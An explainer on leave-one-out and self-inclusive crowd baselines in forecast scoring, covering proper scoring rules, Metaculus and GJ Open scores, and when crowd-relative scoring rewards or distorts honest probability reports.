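# Leave-one-out baselines in peer-relative forecast scoring

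## Proper scoring rules and scores relative to a crowd

A leave-one-out baseline is a crowd score used to judge one forecaster, computed from everyone else's forecasts. On a forecasting platform, people and AI systems give probabilities for future events, such as an election result or a company's sales. Once the outcome is known, the platform scores each forecaster and often reports the difference between that score and the crowd's. With a leave-one-out baseline, the crowd's score is computed separately for each forecaster, so that their own forecasts are excluded.

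### What a proper score does

A scoring rule is a function S(p, x) that assigns a number to the forecast p once the outcome x is known, where x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Higher scores are better here. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) use the same convention in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, but most later papers treat scores as losses, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

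Suppose a forecaster believes the event has probability q. The rule is proper if reporting q gives her the highest expected score, calculated under q. It is strictly proper if every other report gives her a lower expected score.

Some plausible rules fail this test. One such rule gives a forecaster a score equal to the probability she assigned to whatever happened. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a forecasting platform, applies it to whether a fair die will land on six. A forecaster who gives the true chance of about 17% expects 0.72 points, while one who says 5% expects 0.80, so forecasters can raise their expected score by exaggerating.

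The log score and the Brier score do not have this fault. For a yes/no event, the log score is ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it does not. The Brier score, written so that higher is better, is −(x − p)². If a forecaster believes the probability is 80% and reports 80%, she expects a log score of −0.22 with probability 0.8 and −1.61 with probability 0.2, which averages −0.500. If she reports 90% instead, her score rises slightly to −0.11 when the event happens but falls much further, to −2.30, when it does not, for an average of −0.545. The table also shows other reports, the Brier score, and the expected values that Metaculus gives for its Baseline score, a log score rescaled so that a report of 50% scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 100.

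| Report | Expected log score | Expected Brier score | Expected Metaculus Baseline score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.526 | −0.170 | +24 |
| 80% | −0.500 | −0.160 | +28 |
| 90% | −0.545 | −0.170 | +21 |
| 99% | −0.929 | −0.196 | −34 |

Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes q and reports p expects to lose (p − q)² compared with reporting q. Under the log score, the expected loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Both losses are zero only at p = q, and both are very small near it. A report ten percentage points off loses 0.01 on the Brier score. So even a modest gain from elsewhere in the scoring system can move the best report away from 80%.

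The log score's penalty for a wrong forecast grows without limit as the forecast approaches certainty, while the Brier score, in the form used here, never falls below −1. A forecaster who goes from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 on the log score if she is right and loses a further 2.3 if she is wrong. Metaculus therefore restricts forecasts on binary questions to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

Developers also train AI forecasters on these rules. In *AlphaBet* (2026), language models trained to forecast events receive the negative Brier score as their reward, plus a penalty for malformed answers. The paper also points out that the log score is no longer exactly proper once a developer sets a minimum probability to avoid infinite losses. Properness determines where the optimum lies but not how close a finite training run gets to it, so models trained on different proper scores can perform differently.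 *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared five proper scores as rewards, with the model, the data and the number of training steps held fixed. The model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, and the one trained on the log score had the best log score and the lowest calibration error (the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies).

### Why platforms subtract a crowd

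A Brier score of −0.25 may be poor or may be the best anyone could expect, depending on how predictable the questions are. A forecaster who knows that a coin is fair and reports 50% gets −0.25 on every toss. A forecaster who reports 80% for events that happen 95% of the time is off by 15 percentage points, but has a better expected score of −0.07 because those events are easier to predict.

Now suppose the crowd reports 50% on the coins and 90% on the near-certain events. Its expected scores are −0.25 and −0.05. Subtracting these from the forecasters' expected scores gives the coin expert 0 and the careless forecaster −0.02, which is the right order.

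Gneiting and Raftery point out that weather is much harder to predict in some places and seasons than in others, so forecast scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) report in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* that researchers who study forecasting skill usually correct for difficulty in some way. The methods range from standardizing each score against other forecasters' scores on the same question to item response theory, a technique from educational testing that jointly estimates the questions' properties and people's skill. Subtracting a crowd baseline is about the simplest of these corrections.

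Forecasters also answer different questions. The spring 2026 round of FutureEval, a tournament series for AI forecasters, had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. The winner forecast on 288 of them and another strong bot on only 51, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. Raw scores have no good default for a skipped question; a zero, for example, would be a perfect Brier score. On a relative score, zero means the forecaster did as well as the crowd. GJ Open, a public site that grew out of the Good Judgment Project's research on crowd forecasting, gives a zero relative score for skipped questions, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*.

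A relative score depends on who else is forecasting, so the same forecasts would earn less in a stronger field. Metaculus itself cautions that although its human crowd forecast averages 14.8 points against ordinary users of the site, scoring 14.8 in a bot tournament is a different achievement.

Measuring a forecaster against a reference can also make a proper score improper. Meteorologists have long used skill scores, which divide the difference between the forecaster's and a reference forecast's average scores by the difference between a perfect forecast's score and the reference's. Gneiting and Raftery warn that these ratios are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. They credit Murphy (1973) with showing that, for the Brier version, the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

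Timing can also make a dishonest forecast score better than an honest one. Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the life of a question, and some questions can resolve early in only one direction. In Metaculus' worked example, Alex sees a 20% chance of being fired this week and, failing that, a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. Honest forecasts are 24% this week and 5% afterwards. If the platform averages only over the time that the question was open, the honest forecasts have an expected score of +36, while forecasting 99% in the first week and 5% afterwards has an expected score of +68. Metaculus therefore counts the time between an early resolution and the scheduled close as zeros, which changes the expected scores to +56 for the honest forecasts and +48 for the dishonest ones. Both versions use the same log score, so a proper formula does not guarantee that the whole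 system rewards honesty. A platform has to check the full score it awards, including any crowd baseline.

### Ways of combining forecasts

A platform that treats a crowd as one forecaster must combine its members' probabilities. The mean, also called the linear pool, is the sum of the n probabilities divided by n. The median is the middle probability when they are sorted, or the midpoint of the middle two if n is even. The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of the probabilities. It never exceeds the ordinary mean, and a single forecast close to zero lowers it sharply.

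Some forecasts may deserve more weight than others. Weighting by recency favours forecasts that reflect the latest news. GJ Open displays the mean of the most recent 40% of current forecasts, and Metaculus's Community Prediction is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Weighting by track record favours people who have been accurate before. Studies have found this can improve the combined forecast, but Wang, Liu and Chen note in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) that the historical data it needs are often missing.

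Extremizing pushes a combined probability away from 50%, usually by multiplying its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a factor a > 1. With a = 2, a combined forecast of 70% becomes about 84%. Metaculus has used a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which weights forecasters by past performance and then extremizes the result to compensate for systematic human biases.

The combined forecast that a platform displays may not be the one it uses for scoring. GJ Open plots the mean of recent forecasts for information, but compares each forecaster with the median of the individual Brier scores. A forecaster can therefore score better than the plotted mean but worse than the median.

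### Five forecasters and one baseline

Suppose, for the rest of this discussion, that five forecasters answer the same yes/no question. The fifth believes the event has probability 0.8, and the other four report probabilities that average 0.5. The platform uses a proper score, combines forecasts by taking their mean unless otherwise stated, and ranks people by how far they beat the crowd.

The combined forecast depends on whether the platform includes the fifth forecaster's own report. If it averages all five reports, the combined forecast is 0.56 when she reports honestly and 0.58 when she reports 0.9. If it averages only the other four, the combined forecast is 0.5 whatever she reports. Her self-weight w, the share of the combined forecast that comes from her own report, is one fifth in the first case and zero in the second.

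Including the fifth forecaster's report in the baseline it is compared with has practical advantages. The platform can use one crowd number for everybody, and it can be the same number it displays. Among a thousand equally weighted forecasters, each person's share of the mean is only a tenth of a percent. The objection is that she influences her own baseline, and with some baselines she can raise her expected score by reporting something other than 0.8.

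A self-inclusive baseline contains the scored forecaster's own forecast, while a leave-one-out baseline contains every forecast except hers. The platform can build either kind by averaging the individual scores or by scoring one combined forecast, but it must recalculate a leave-one-out baseline for each forecaster. It excludes only the forecast under the name being scored, so forecasts from the same person's second account or from another copy of the same AI model stay in the baseline.

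### Who leaves the forecaster out

Even people who know the theory of proper scores well differ on whether to include the scored forecaster in the crowd baseline. Metaculus leaves that person out. Its Peer score compares a forecast with all the other predictions on the question, and its older Relative score used the median of the others. GJ Open uses the median of all users with an active forecast, including the person being scored. Cleaning the Glass, a basketball statistics site, does something similar. According to its *Predict Scoring FAQ*, it compares each user with the median of every user's latest prediction for each hour that a question was open. The standardized Brier score that Atanasov and Himmelstein use in research subtracts the mean over all forecasters in the same experimental condition, including the scored forecaster.

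Tests of AI forecasters also use these scores. FutureEval ranks its bots by the Peer score at the moment a question closes. To compare two parties, such as a team of bots and a team of professional forecasters, Metaculus uses a head-to-head version in which the baseline is the opponent. This score is 100 times the log of the ratio between the probabilities that the two gave to the actual outcome.

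Other tests use a prediction market as the crowd. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), an environment for testing and training AI forecasters on past questions, measures an agent by its log score minus that of the market price at the time. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's *Foresight Arena* (2026) scores agents by Alpha, their edge over the market consensus. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) credits *Foresight Arena* with a proof that Alpha is strictly proper. An agent that submits forecasts but never trades does not contribute to the price, so the market baseline already excludes it. *Foresight Arena* puts a typical Alpha over a busy, well-calibrated market at 0.01 to 0.03 on the Brier scale, so a baseline shift of 0.01 or 0.02 can change which agents appear to beat the market.

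Crowds are also used to train AI forecasters, either as a target or as a comparison group. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) rewards a model for matching the prices of high-volume prediction markets, on the grounds that the final yes-or-no outcome depends too much on chance. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the choice between outcome and market rewards as a tradeoff between variance and bias. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, the family of training methods used in the comparison of five scoring rules above, the crowd is a set of forecasts that one model produces for the same question, and the algorithm rates each one relative to the group.

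## Subtracting the average score or the score of the average forecast

A platform can compute a baseline score from a crowd's forecasts in two ways. It can score each person and average the scores (an average-of-scores baseline), or combine the forecasts and score the combination (a score-of-aggregate baseline). The two baselines usually differ. If two people forecast 20% and 80% and the event happens, their Brier scores are −0.64 and −0.04, which average −0.34, but their mean forecast of 50% scores −0.25.

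The choice of baseline largely determines whether a platform needs to leave out the scored forecaster. If the baseline is the mean of the forecasters' scores, including her score only shrinks her relative score, and honest reporting remains her best policy. If the baseline is the score of the mean forecast, including her forecast gives her a reason to misreport whenever she disagrees with the others.

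### Averaging the scores

Suppose there are N forecasters. Write Sᵢ for the score of forecaster i and Aᵢ for the mean score of the other N − 1. The self-inclusive mean is then [Sᵢ + (N − 1)Aᵢ]/N, and subtracting it from her score gives

Sᵢ − [Sᵢ + (N − 1)Aᵢ]/N = [(N − 1)/N] × (Sᵢ − Aᵢ).

The rightmost bracket is her leave-one-out score. Her report doesn't affect Aᵢ, and (N − 1)/N is a positive constant, so the same report maximizes both versions. Both are therefore proper if S is proper.

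In the running example, suppose the four other forecasters report 30%, 40%, 60% and 70%. The fifth forecaster believes the probability is 80%, so she expects their Brier scores to be −0.41, −0.32, −0.20 and −0.17, which average −0.275. If she honestly reports 80%, her expected score is −0.16 and her leave-one-out score is 0.115. Including her own score in the average raises the baseline to −0.252 and lowers her relative score to 0.092, which is four fifths of 0.115. If she reports 75% instead, the two relative scores fall to 0.1125 and 0.090.

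She influences her own baseline here. Each point she adds to her score raises the average by a fifth of a point, so her relative score rises by four fifths of a point. She can raise her relative score only by scoring better.

Mantic, a forecasting company, writes Metaculus's Peer score with an average over all N forecasters, including the one being scored, while Metaculus averages over only the others. On a single question, this difference changes neither the ranking nor the best report. Across questions it can change the ranking, because including the forecaster being scored multiplies their score by (N − 1)/N, which is 0.5 with two forecasters and 0.99 with a hundred. Someone who did well mainly on questions with few forecasters would rank lower under Mantic's version.

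### Scoring the average

Now let the platform score the crowd's mean forecast, with the fifth forecaster's report in it. She believes the probability is q and reports p, the others' reports average b, and her self-weight is w. The mean forecast is

m = wp + (1 − w)b.

Her relative Brier score is −(x − p)² + (x − m)². When she takes its expected value under q, the part that comes from the unpredictability of the event itself appears in both terms and cancels, leaving

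(q − m)² − (q − p)².

The first term is the crowd's error as she sees it, and the second is her own. An honest report makes the second term zero, but she can also gain by making the first one larger. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives q − p = w(q − m), and substituting for m gives her best report:

p = (q + wb)/(1 + w).

With q = 0.8, b = 0.5 and w = 0.2, that is 0.9/1.2, or 0.75. If she reports 80%, the mean forecast is 56% and her expected relative score is 0.24² = 0.0576. If she reports 75%, the mean forecast is 55% and her expected relative score is 0.25² − 0.05² = 0.0600.

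She gains by withholding information. She thinks the others' forecasts are too low, and her report pulls the mean forecast towards what she believes is right, which makes it harder to beat. Holding back five percentage points worsens her own expected score by 0.0025 but worsens the crowd's by 0.0049.

In this setting, a small amount of shading always raises her expected relative score, because her own loss grows with the square of the shading while the damage to the crowd's forecast grows in direct proportion to it. The same reasoning applies to any smooth, strictly proper score, so switching from the Brier score to the log score doesn't remove the incentive. With the log score and the same numbers, her best report is about 76%, which raises her expected relative score from 0.128 to 0.131.

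Competing against the crowd here encourages the forecaster to move her forecast towards the crowd's, not to exaggerate. She gains by doing this unless her belief already equals the others' average. To adjust by the right amount, she needs an estimate of that average, and platforms that display a crowd forecast provide a good one.

How much this matters depends on the number of forecasters. In the table, her belief stays at 80%, the others' average stays at 50%, and everyone has equal weight.

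| Forecasters | Self-weight w | Best report | Expected relative score if honest | Expected relative score at best report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 70.0% | 0.0225 | 0.0300 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 75.0% | 0.0576 | 0.0600 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 78.6% | 0.0812 | 0.0814 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 79.7% | 0.08821 | 0.08822 |

The general formula for the gain is (q − b)² × w²(1 − w)/(1 + w). Because the formula includes the square of the self-weight w, halving w cuts the gain to roughly a quarter. With a hundred equally weighted forecasters, the gain is less than a hundred-thousandth of a Brier point, so hardly anyone would bother to pursue it. With five forecasters it is about 4% of the relative score, and with two it is a third.

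The distortion does not necessarily damage the crowd forecast. Suppose all five forecasters know one another's reports, keep their original beliefs and each choose the best report given what the others report. Each then reports a mixture of four fifths of her own belief and one fifth of the crowd's mean. If their beliefs are 30%, 40%, 60%, 70% and 80%, they report 35.2%, 43.2%, 59.2%, 67.2% and 75.2%. Both sets average 56%, but the individual reports understate how much the forecasters disagree and no longer show what each of them believed. This is a serious fault if the platform is meant to measure individual skill, and a smaller one if it is used only to obtain the mean.

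Leaving the forecaster out sets w to zero. The baseline is then the score of b alone, which doesn't depend on p, so her best report is q. In the running example, an honest report has an expected relative score of 0.3² = 0.09, and a report of 75% lowers it to 0.0875. The same holds for any proper score and any way of combining the others' forecasts, because her report doesn't change the baseline.

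### Competitive scoring rules and the Peer score

Economists and decision theorists worked out a leave-one-out average well before forecasting platforms adopted it. In *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, Kilgour and Gerchak (2004) consider several people who predict an event and then make or receive payments that depend on their predictions and the outcome. They require the payments to be anonymous, neutral and truth-inducing. In the usual sense of these terms, the payments don't depend on who the forecasters are, they treat the event and its opposite alike, and they make an honest report each forecaster's best choice.

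Their solution is to centre each forecaster's payment on the average payment to all the other forecasters. If cᵢ is a subsidy fixed in advance, forecaster i receives

cᵢ + S(pᵢ, x) − (average of S(pⱼ, x) over everyone else).

The payments add up to zero without subsidies, so the forecasters are betting among themselves. If the organizer adds subsidies, it knows the total bill before the outcome. Kilgour and Gerchak therefore suggest using the method for bets among several parties and for surveys in which a researcher with a fixed budget wants to pay people for truthful probabilities.

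*The Parimutuel Kelly Probability Scoring Rule* makes a seemingly small change to this scheme by treating the contest as one among Kelly bettors, who choose their stakes to maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth. The modified score imitates a prediction market among the forecasters, but it is no longer proper. The paper argues that near-honesty is still a Nash equilibrium under realistic conditions, meaning that no forecaster gains by departing from it alone.

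The arithmetic of a simple betting pool suggests where the trouble comes from. Suppose everyone starts with the same stake and splits it between "yes" and "no" in proportion to their probabilities, and those who bet on the right outcome share the whole pot in proportion to those bets. A forecaster who gave that outcome probability p ends up with p/m times her stake, where m is the mean probability everyone gave it, including her. The logarithm of p/m is her log score minus the log score of the self-inclusive mean forecast, the baseline that made 76% the best report above.

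Metaculus's Peer score has the same form as the 2004 rule, with the log score as S and a scale factor of 100. If pᵢ is the probability that forecaster i gave to the outcome that occurred, then

Peer score = 100 × [ln pᵢ − (average of ln pⱼ over everyone else)].

Metaculus introduced it in late 2023, and Metaculus credits the forecaster Nuño Sempere with first suggesting the idea behind it.

Here is how the score works for three people who forecast 80%, 40% and 20% on a yes/no question.

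| Forecast | Log score if yes | Peer score if yes | Log score if no | Peer score if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −0.223 | +104.0 | −1.609 | −124.2 |
| 40% | −0.916 | 0.0 | −0.511 | +40.5 |
| 20% | −1.609 | −104.0 | −0.223 | +83.7 |

If the event happens, the first forecaster's log score is −0.223 and the other two average −1.263. The difference is 1.040, or 104 points. Each column of Peer scores adds up to zero.

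The Peer score can also look like a comparison with a combined forecast. The average of several logarithms is the logarithm of the geometric mean, so Metaculus can rewrite the formula as

Peer score = 100 × (ln pᵢ − ln G),

where G is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the other forecasters gave to the actual outcome. For the first forecaster in the table, G is the square root of 0.4 × 0.2, or 28.3%, if the event happens. If it doesn't happen, G is the square root of 0.6 × 0.8, or 69.3%. Those two figures add up to 97.6%, so they are not a probability forecast that anybody could have submitted. They are just another way of writing an average of scores. The Peer score would therefore survive the inclusion of the forecaster's own report, with only the change of scale worked out above.

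### What normalizing does

A platform might reasonably prefer a baseline that is a real forecast. To get one from geometric means, it divides the geometric means for "yes" and "no" by their sum, Z, so that the results add up to 100%. The scored forecaster's relative log score against this normalized forecast is

ln pᵢ − ln(G/Z) = (ln pᵢ − ln G) + ln Z.

If G includes her own report, the bracket is the self-inclusive average-of-scores version, which is harmless, but the extra term, ln Z, is not. It has the same value whether or not the event happens, and it depends only on how much the forecasters agree. It is zero when they all give the same probability and negative when they disagree. Every forecaster therefore gains a little by moving closer to the others, regardless of what she believes.

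If the other four forecasters in the running example all report 50%, the extra term is −0.035 when the fifth reports 80%, −0.023 when she reports 75%, and zero when she also reports 50%. Her best report under this baseline is about 75%. It satisfies q − p = w(q − g), where g is the normalized crowd forecast. This condition has the same form as the one derived earlier for the Brier score and an ordinary mean. Shading her report this way raises her expected relative score from 11.9 to 12.6 in Metaculus's units.

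When the geometric mean includes the forecaster's own forecast, the score is proper before normalization and improper afterwards. A developer who tries to correct the Peer formula by making its baseline add up to 100% therefore changes the incentives, unless the formula also leaves the forecaster out. In that case, Z depends only on the others' forecasts, so adding ln Z doesn't change her best report.

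### Medians at Metaculus and GJ Open

Before the Peer score, Metaculus tournaments used the Relative score, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the forecaster's probability to a median. Metaculus's documentation is inconsistent about which predictions that median includes. The scores FAQ defines it as the median of all other predictions, which would make it a leave-one-out baseline. But according to the current edition of the same FAQ, a positive tournament score also means the forecaster was on average better than the Community Prediction, which includes everyone.

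The best evidence of how Metaculus actually calculates its tournament scores is a worked example it published (Metaculus, 2022), in which the median includes the forecaster being scored. On the first day of a question about whether Tokyo would hold the Olympics in 2021, forecaster A says 10% and forecaster C says 20%. The median in the example is 15%, and A's score is ln(10/15), or −0.41. Without A, the median would have been C's 20% and A's score would have been −0.69. Elsewhere in the example, a lone forecaster at 30% scores zero against a median of 30%, although there is nobody else to compare her with. A tutorial is weaker evidence than the scoring code, but its numbers are unambiguous and inconsistent with the FAQ's definition.

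The effect of including the forecaster in a median depends on whether the number of forecasters is odd or even. With an unweighted median of an odd number of forecasts on a yes/no question, misreporting never raises her expected score. If her belief lies above or below the middle of the crowd, someone else's forecast is the median, and small changes in her report don't move it. If her belief is in the middle, her own forecast is the median and her relative score is zero. She would also score zero by reporting any other number between the forecasts on either side of hers, so the score is proper but not strictly proper.

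With an even number of forecasts, the median is the midpoint of the middle two, and someone who supplies one of them has a self-weight of one half. Suppose three people report 30%, 50% and 90%, and a fourth believes the probability is 80%. If she reports 80%, the median is 65% and her expected relative Brier score is 0.0225. If she reports 70%, the median falls to 60% and her expected score rises to 0.0300. These scores match those for a mean of two forecasters. Metaculus's example of A and C is such a case. A median therefore removes most people's influence on their own baseline but can leave a few people near the middle with a great deal of it. This can happen even in a large crowd, but the forecasts next to the middle are then usually close together, which leaves those people little room to exploit their influence.

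GJ Open, by contrast, takes the median of the individual Brier scores, including the forecaster's own. It does this for each day that a question is open, averages her daily differences from the median over the days on which she had a forecast, and multiplies the result by her participation rate, the share of possible days on which she had one. (GJ Open adds up the squared errors for both answers to a yes/no question and treats lower scores as better, so its numbers have the opposite sign and twice the size of those used here.)

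For an odd number of forecasters and a yes/no question, the median score is also the score of the median forecast. Once the outcome is known, ranking people by Brier score is the same as ranking them by the probability they gave, so the same person is in the middle of both lists. With an even number of forecasters, the two can differ. In the example with forecasts of 30%, 50% and 90%, an honest fourth forecaster would share the middle of the list with the person at 50%, whichever way the question resolved. GJ Open's method would average those two people's scores. Her relative score would then be half the difference between them, with an expected value of 0.045 if she reports 80% and 0.040 if she reports 70%. Shading her forecast no longer improves her expected score, for the same reason that it doesn't against a mean of scores.

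On yes/no questions, then, GJ Open's baseline keeps honest reporting optimal on any given day even though it includes the forecaster. Scoring the median forecast itself, as Cleaning the Glass does, doesn't guarantee this when the number of forecasters is even. The argument for GJ Open doesn't necessarily extend to questions with three or more answers. On those questions, two people's ranking can reverse from one outcome to another even though neither forecast was higher or lower overall, so the forecaster in the middle may change in ways that a participant could try to exploit.

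### What the scores add up to

When the baseline is a leave-one-out average of scores, everyone's relative scores on a question add up to zero. Each person's score is counted once in their own relative score, and 1/(N − 1) of it is subtracted from each of the other N − 1 people's, so it cancels out. Including everyone in the average also gives a total of zero, because it only shrinks every relative score by the same factor.

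A leave-one-out mean forecast does not have this property. The Brier and log scores are concave, so an average forecast scores at least as high as the average of the separate scores. Each forecaster's baseline is therefore at least as high as the others' average score, and the relative scores add up to zero or less. The total is zero only if every baseline combines identical forecasts.

The earlier forecasts of 80%, 40% and 20% can also be compared using the Brier score, with leave-one-out means of 30%, 50% and 60% as their respective baselines. If the event happens, the relative scores are +0.45, −0.11 and −0.48, which total −0.14. If it doesn't happen, they are −0.55, +0.09 and +0.32, which also total −0.14. The total is the same because, under the Brier score, it equals minus the sum of the variances of the forecasts within each baseline, so it becomes more negative as the forecasters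 disagree more. Including all three forecasts in every baseline would make the total −0.19, so excluding each forecaster's own forecast doesn't cause the deficit.

Conversely, a crowd forecast does well when a platform scores it as if it came from one person. The mean of the three forecasts is 46.7%. In Metaculus's units, its log score is about 15 points higher than the average of the three forecasts' log scores, whether or not the event happens. Metaculus gives much the same explanation for its Community Prediction's positive Peer score, noting that "the score of the mean is not the mean of the scores".

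A negative total doesn't show how many individuals scored below zero, since one very bad forecast can account for most of it. At Metaculus, however, most forecasters had negative Relative scores. *Scores and medals* (Sylvain, 2023), Metaculus's account of its change from Relative to Peer scores, attributes this to the difficulty of beating the Community Prediction. According to Metaculus, many people found their negative scores demoralizing and were less inclined to enter tournaments. Peer scores always average zero, and many users have positive Peer scores.

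Metaculus's Trade Signal Tournament provides further evidence of how strong the median was. Metaculus calculated that a bot that only copied the median would have come first and won about 15% of the prize pool, with a Relative score of zero on every question. Prizes also depended on how long forecasters had been active on each question, which would have helped the bot, but a score of zero could win only if few people did much better.

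Metaculus had another practical reason for the change. While it scored people against the Community Prediction, any improvement in how it combined forecasts would have lowered their scores, so it had held back from upgrades. The Peer score doesn't use the Community Prediction, so Metaculus can change the Community Prediction without affecting Peer scores. The change also removed a forecaster's influence on her own baseline, though neither reason concerned that problem.

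Metaculus later chose a tournament formula that makes prizes proportional to the square of a forecaster's total Peer score. Sylvain argues in *New Tournament Scoring* that a strong reason for using it is that easy questions leave Peer totals unchanged. If a tournament added five questions so easy that everybody answered 99.9%, someone with 1,200 Baseline points, which are measured against a fixed 50%, would rise to 1,700. Someone with 600 Peer points would stay at 600, because everybody would do equally well on those questions.

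The older score remains in some tournaments because Metaculus let those already running keep the scoring system they had started with. In March 2025, its records still listed the legacy relative score for the tournament that includes RyanBeck's 2022 question, *What will world real GDP growth per capita be in the following years?* That tournament doesn't close until May 2027.

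## What exclusion guarantees, and the assumptions it needs

Leaving a forecaster out of her own baseline guarantees that she can't raise her expected relative score by misreporting, provided that nothing else connects her report to the baseline. To state this exactly, write X for the outcome, B for the baseline score, and E for an expected value under her own beliefs. Suppose the joint distribution of B and X is the same whatever she reports. Her report then affects neither the chance of the event nor the baseline score she should expect with each outcome. For any report p,

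E[S(p, X) − B] = E[S(p, X)] − E[B].

The last term is the same for every p, so the same report maximizes her relative score and her own score. If S is strictly proper, that report is her belief q. The argument also needs E[B] to be finite. With the log score, E[B] is not finite if even one other forecaster gives 0% to an event that may happen, but Metaculus prevents this by limiting forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

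The condition is sufficient for rewarding honesty, but not necessary. An average of scores that includes the forecaster's own violates it and still rewards honesty, because including her score only rescales her relative score.

The baseline doesn't have to be accurate. The table shows four cases in which the fifth forecaster believes the probability is 80% but holds different beliefs about the forecast she will be compared with.

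| What she expects the others' combined forecast to be | Expected baseline score | Expected relative score if she reports 80% | Expected relative score if she reports 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% whatever happens | −0.2500 | +0.0900 | +0.0800 |
| 5% whatever happens | −0.7225 | +0.5625 | +0.5525 |
| 90% if the event is coming, 10% if not | −0.0100 | −0.1500 | −0.1600 |
| 90% if the event is coming, 50% if not | −0.0580 | −0.1020 | −0.1120 |

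In the second row, the others are badly wrong. In the third, they know far more than she does, and she expects to lose to them. In the fourth, they are better at recognizing one outcome than the other. In each case, exaggerating to 90% makes her expected score 0.01 worse.

The last two rows matter because the early theory didn't cover them. Kilgour and Gerchak's definition of truthfulness treats the other reports as fixed numbers, which suits bettors who have agreed to disagree. But most forecasters think the others know something they don't, so they expect the crowd's forecast to be higher if the event is going to happen. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) prove in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that subtracting the others' average score keeps honest reporting optimal under any joint distribution of the outcome and the other reports. If a forecaster sees the crowd's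 forecast before submitting and changes her mind, her new belief becomes the honest report.

### Subtracting and dividing

Dividing by a leave-one-out baseline doesn't work, even though her report has no effect on the baseline. Suppose the platform uses the skill score

1 − (her squared error)/(the baseline's squared error),

and the others' combined forecast is 90%. If the event happens, the baseline's squared error is 0.01, so the platform multiplies hers by 100. If it doesn't happen, the baseline's squared error is 0.81 and the platform multiplies hers by only 1.23. A forecaster who believes 80% should then worry almost exclusively about the case where the event happens. Her best report is 99.7%, which raises her expected skill score from −2.36 to +0.75.

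Her best odds to report are her true odds multiplied by the square of the baseline's odds, here 4 × 9², or 324 to 1. A baseline of 60% would move her best report from 80% to 90%. A baseline of 50% would leave it at 80%, because the baseline's squared error is the same whether or not the event happens. If the platform instead divides once, after averaging over many questions, a single outcome barely changes the divisor, so the problem shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows, as Murphy found.

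Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, trace this kind of failure to a 1982 lemma of Lindley's. A strictly proper score multiplied by a positive factor stays strictly proper if the factor is the same for every outcome, but is generally no longer proper if the factor differs between outcomes. So a platform can multiply Peer scores by 100, or give a question half weight in a tournament, as long as the factor doesn't depend on how the question resolves.

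The factor can differ between outcomes even when it looks like a constant. Suppose a platform pays a forecaster her own score multiplied by a colleague's reported probability. If that report were a known number, she would have no reason to lie. But if she thinks the colleague is always right, she expects him to report 0% when the event won't happen, which would leave her with nothing. She should therefore report 100% whatever she believes. Witkowski and colleagues find a milder version of this problem in a published payment scheme where some forecasters' reports set the scale of other forecasters' scores. In their example, a forecaster who believes the probability is 80% does best by reporting 84%.

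They also consider a contest that gives each entrant a chance of winning equal to her share of the total score. A forecaster who believes 50%, and faces one opponent who will report 100% regardless, wins with probability 0.714 if she reports honestly and 0.745 if she reports 80%. Dividing by the total score rewards this misreport because the total is smaller when the opponent is wrong.

Time can also supply the factor, as in the earlier example of Alex's job. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, find the same flaw at GJ Open, where the participation rate covers only the time until a question resolves. In their example, a question has a 10% chance of resolving "yes" after two weeks and otherwise resolves "no" after a year. The first two weeks make up the whole score if it resolves "yes", but only 2/52 of the score if it resolves "no". The forecast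 with the best expected score for those two weeks is therefore 74%. Subtracting a baseline doesn't help, because the platform applies the same weight to both scores. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the flaw and that its in-house platform for its best forecasters uses a proper scoring rule.

The factor can even come from the forecaster's own preferences. Suppose she values points more if she receives them soon than at the deadline, and the event can happen early but can't be ruled out early. She then has a reason to report too high a probability, since only a "yes" can earn her points early. Hoga and Lehmann looked for this in Metaculus data, using 775 questions with a fixed resolution date and 798 that could resolve early only as "yes". When forecasters said 25%, the event happened 23.2% of the time on the fixed-date questions and 17.1% of the time on those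 that could resolve early. The gap remained when they balanced the topics and compared each of 202 forecasters' results across the two kinds of question.

Impatience may not be the whole explanation. In Hoga and Lehmann's model, impatience alone could produce that gap only if forecasters valued an early reward nearly 50% more than one at the deadline, which is a large difference for points on a website. Habitually overestimating how soon things change would produce the same gap. A leave-one-out baseline can't remove the gap in either case.

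### When the others react

A leave-one-out baseline excludes the forecaster's report but not its influence on the other forecasters. Suppose the other four can see the fifth forecaster's report and each moves a fifth of the way towards it. If their average was 50%, it becomes 56% when she reports 80% and 55% when she reports 75%. A crowd mean that includes her with a self-weight of one fifth gives the same figures, so her best report is again 75%.

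Switching to an average-of-scores baseline doesn't help here. Including the forecaster's own score in that baseline doesn't distort her incentives, but her influence on everyone else's scores still does. Under the Brier score, and with the same reactions, her best report is 75% with either kind of baseline.

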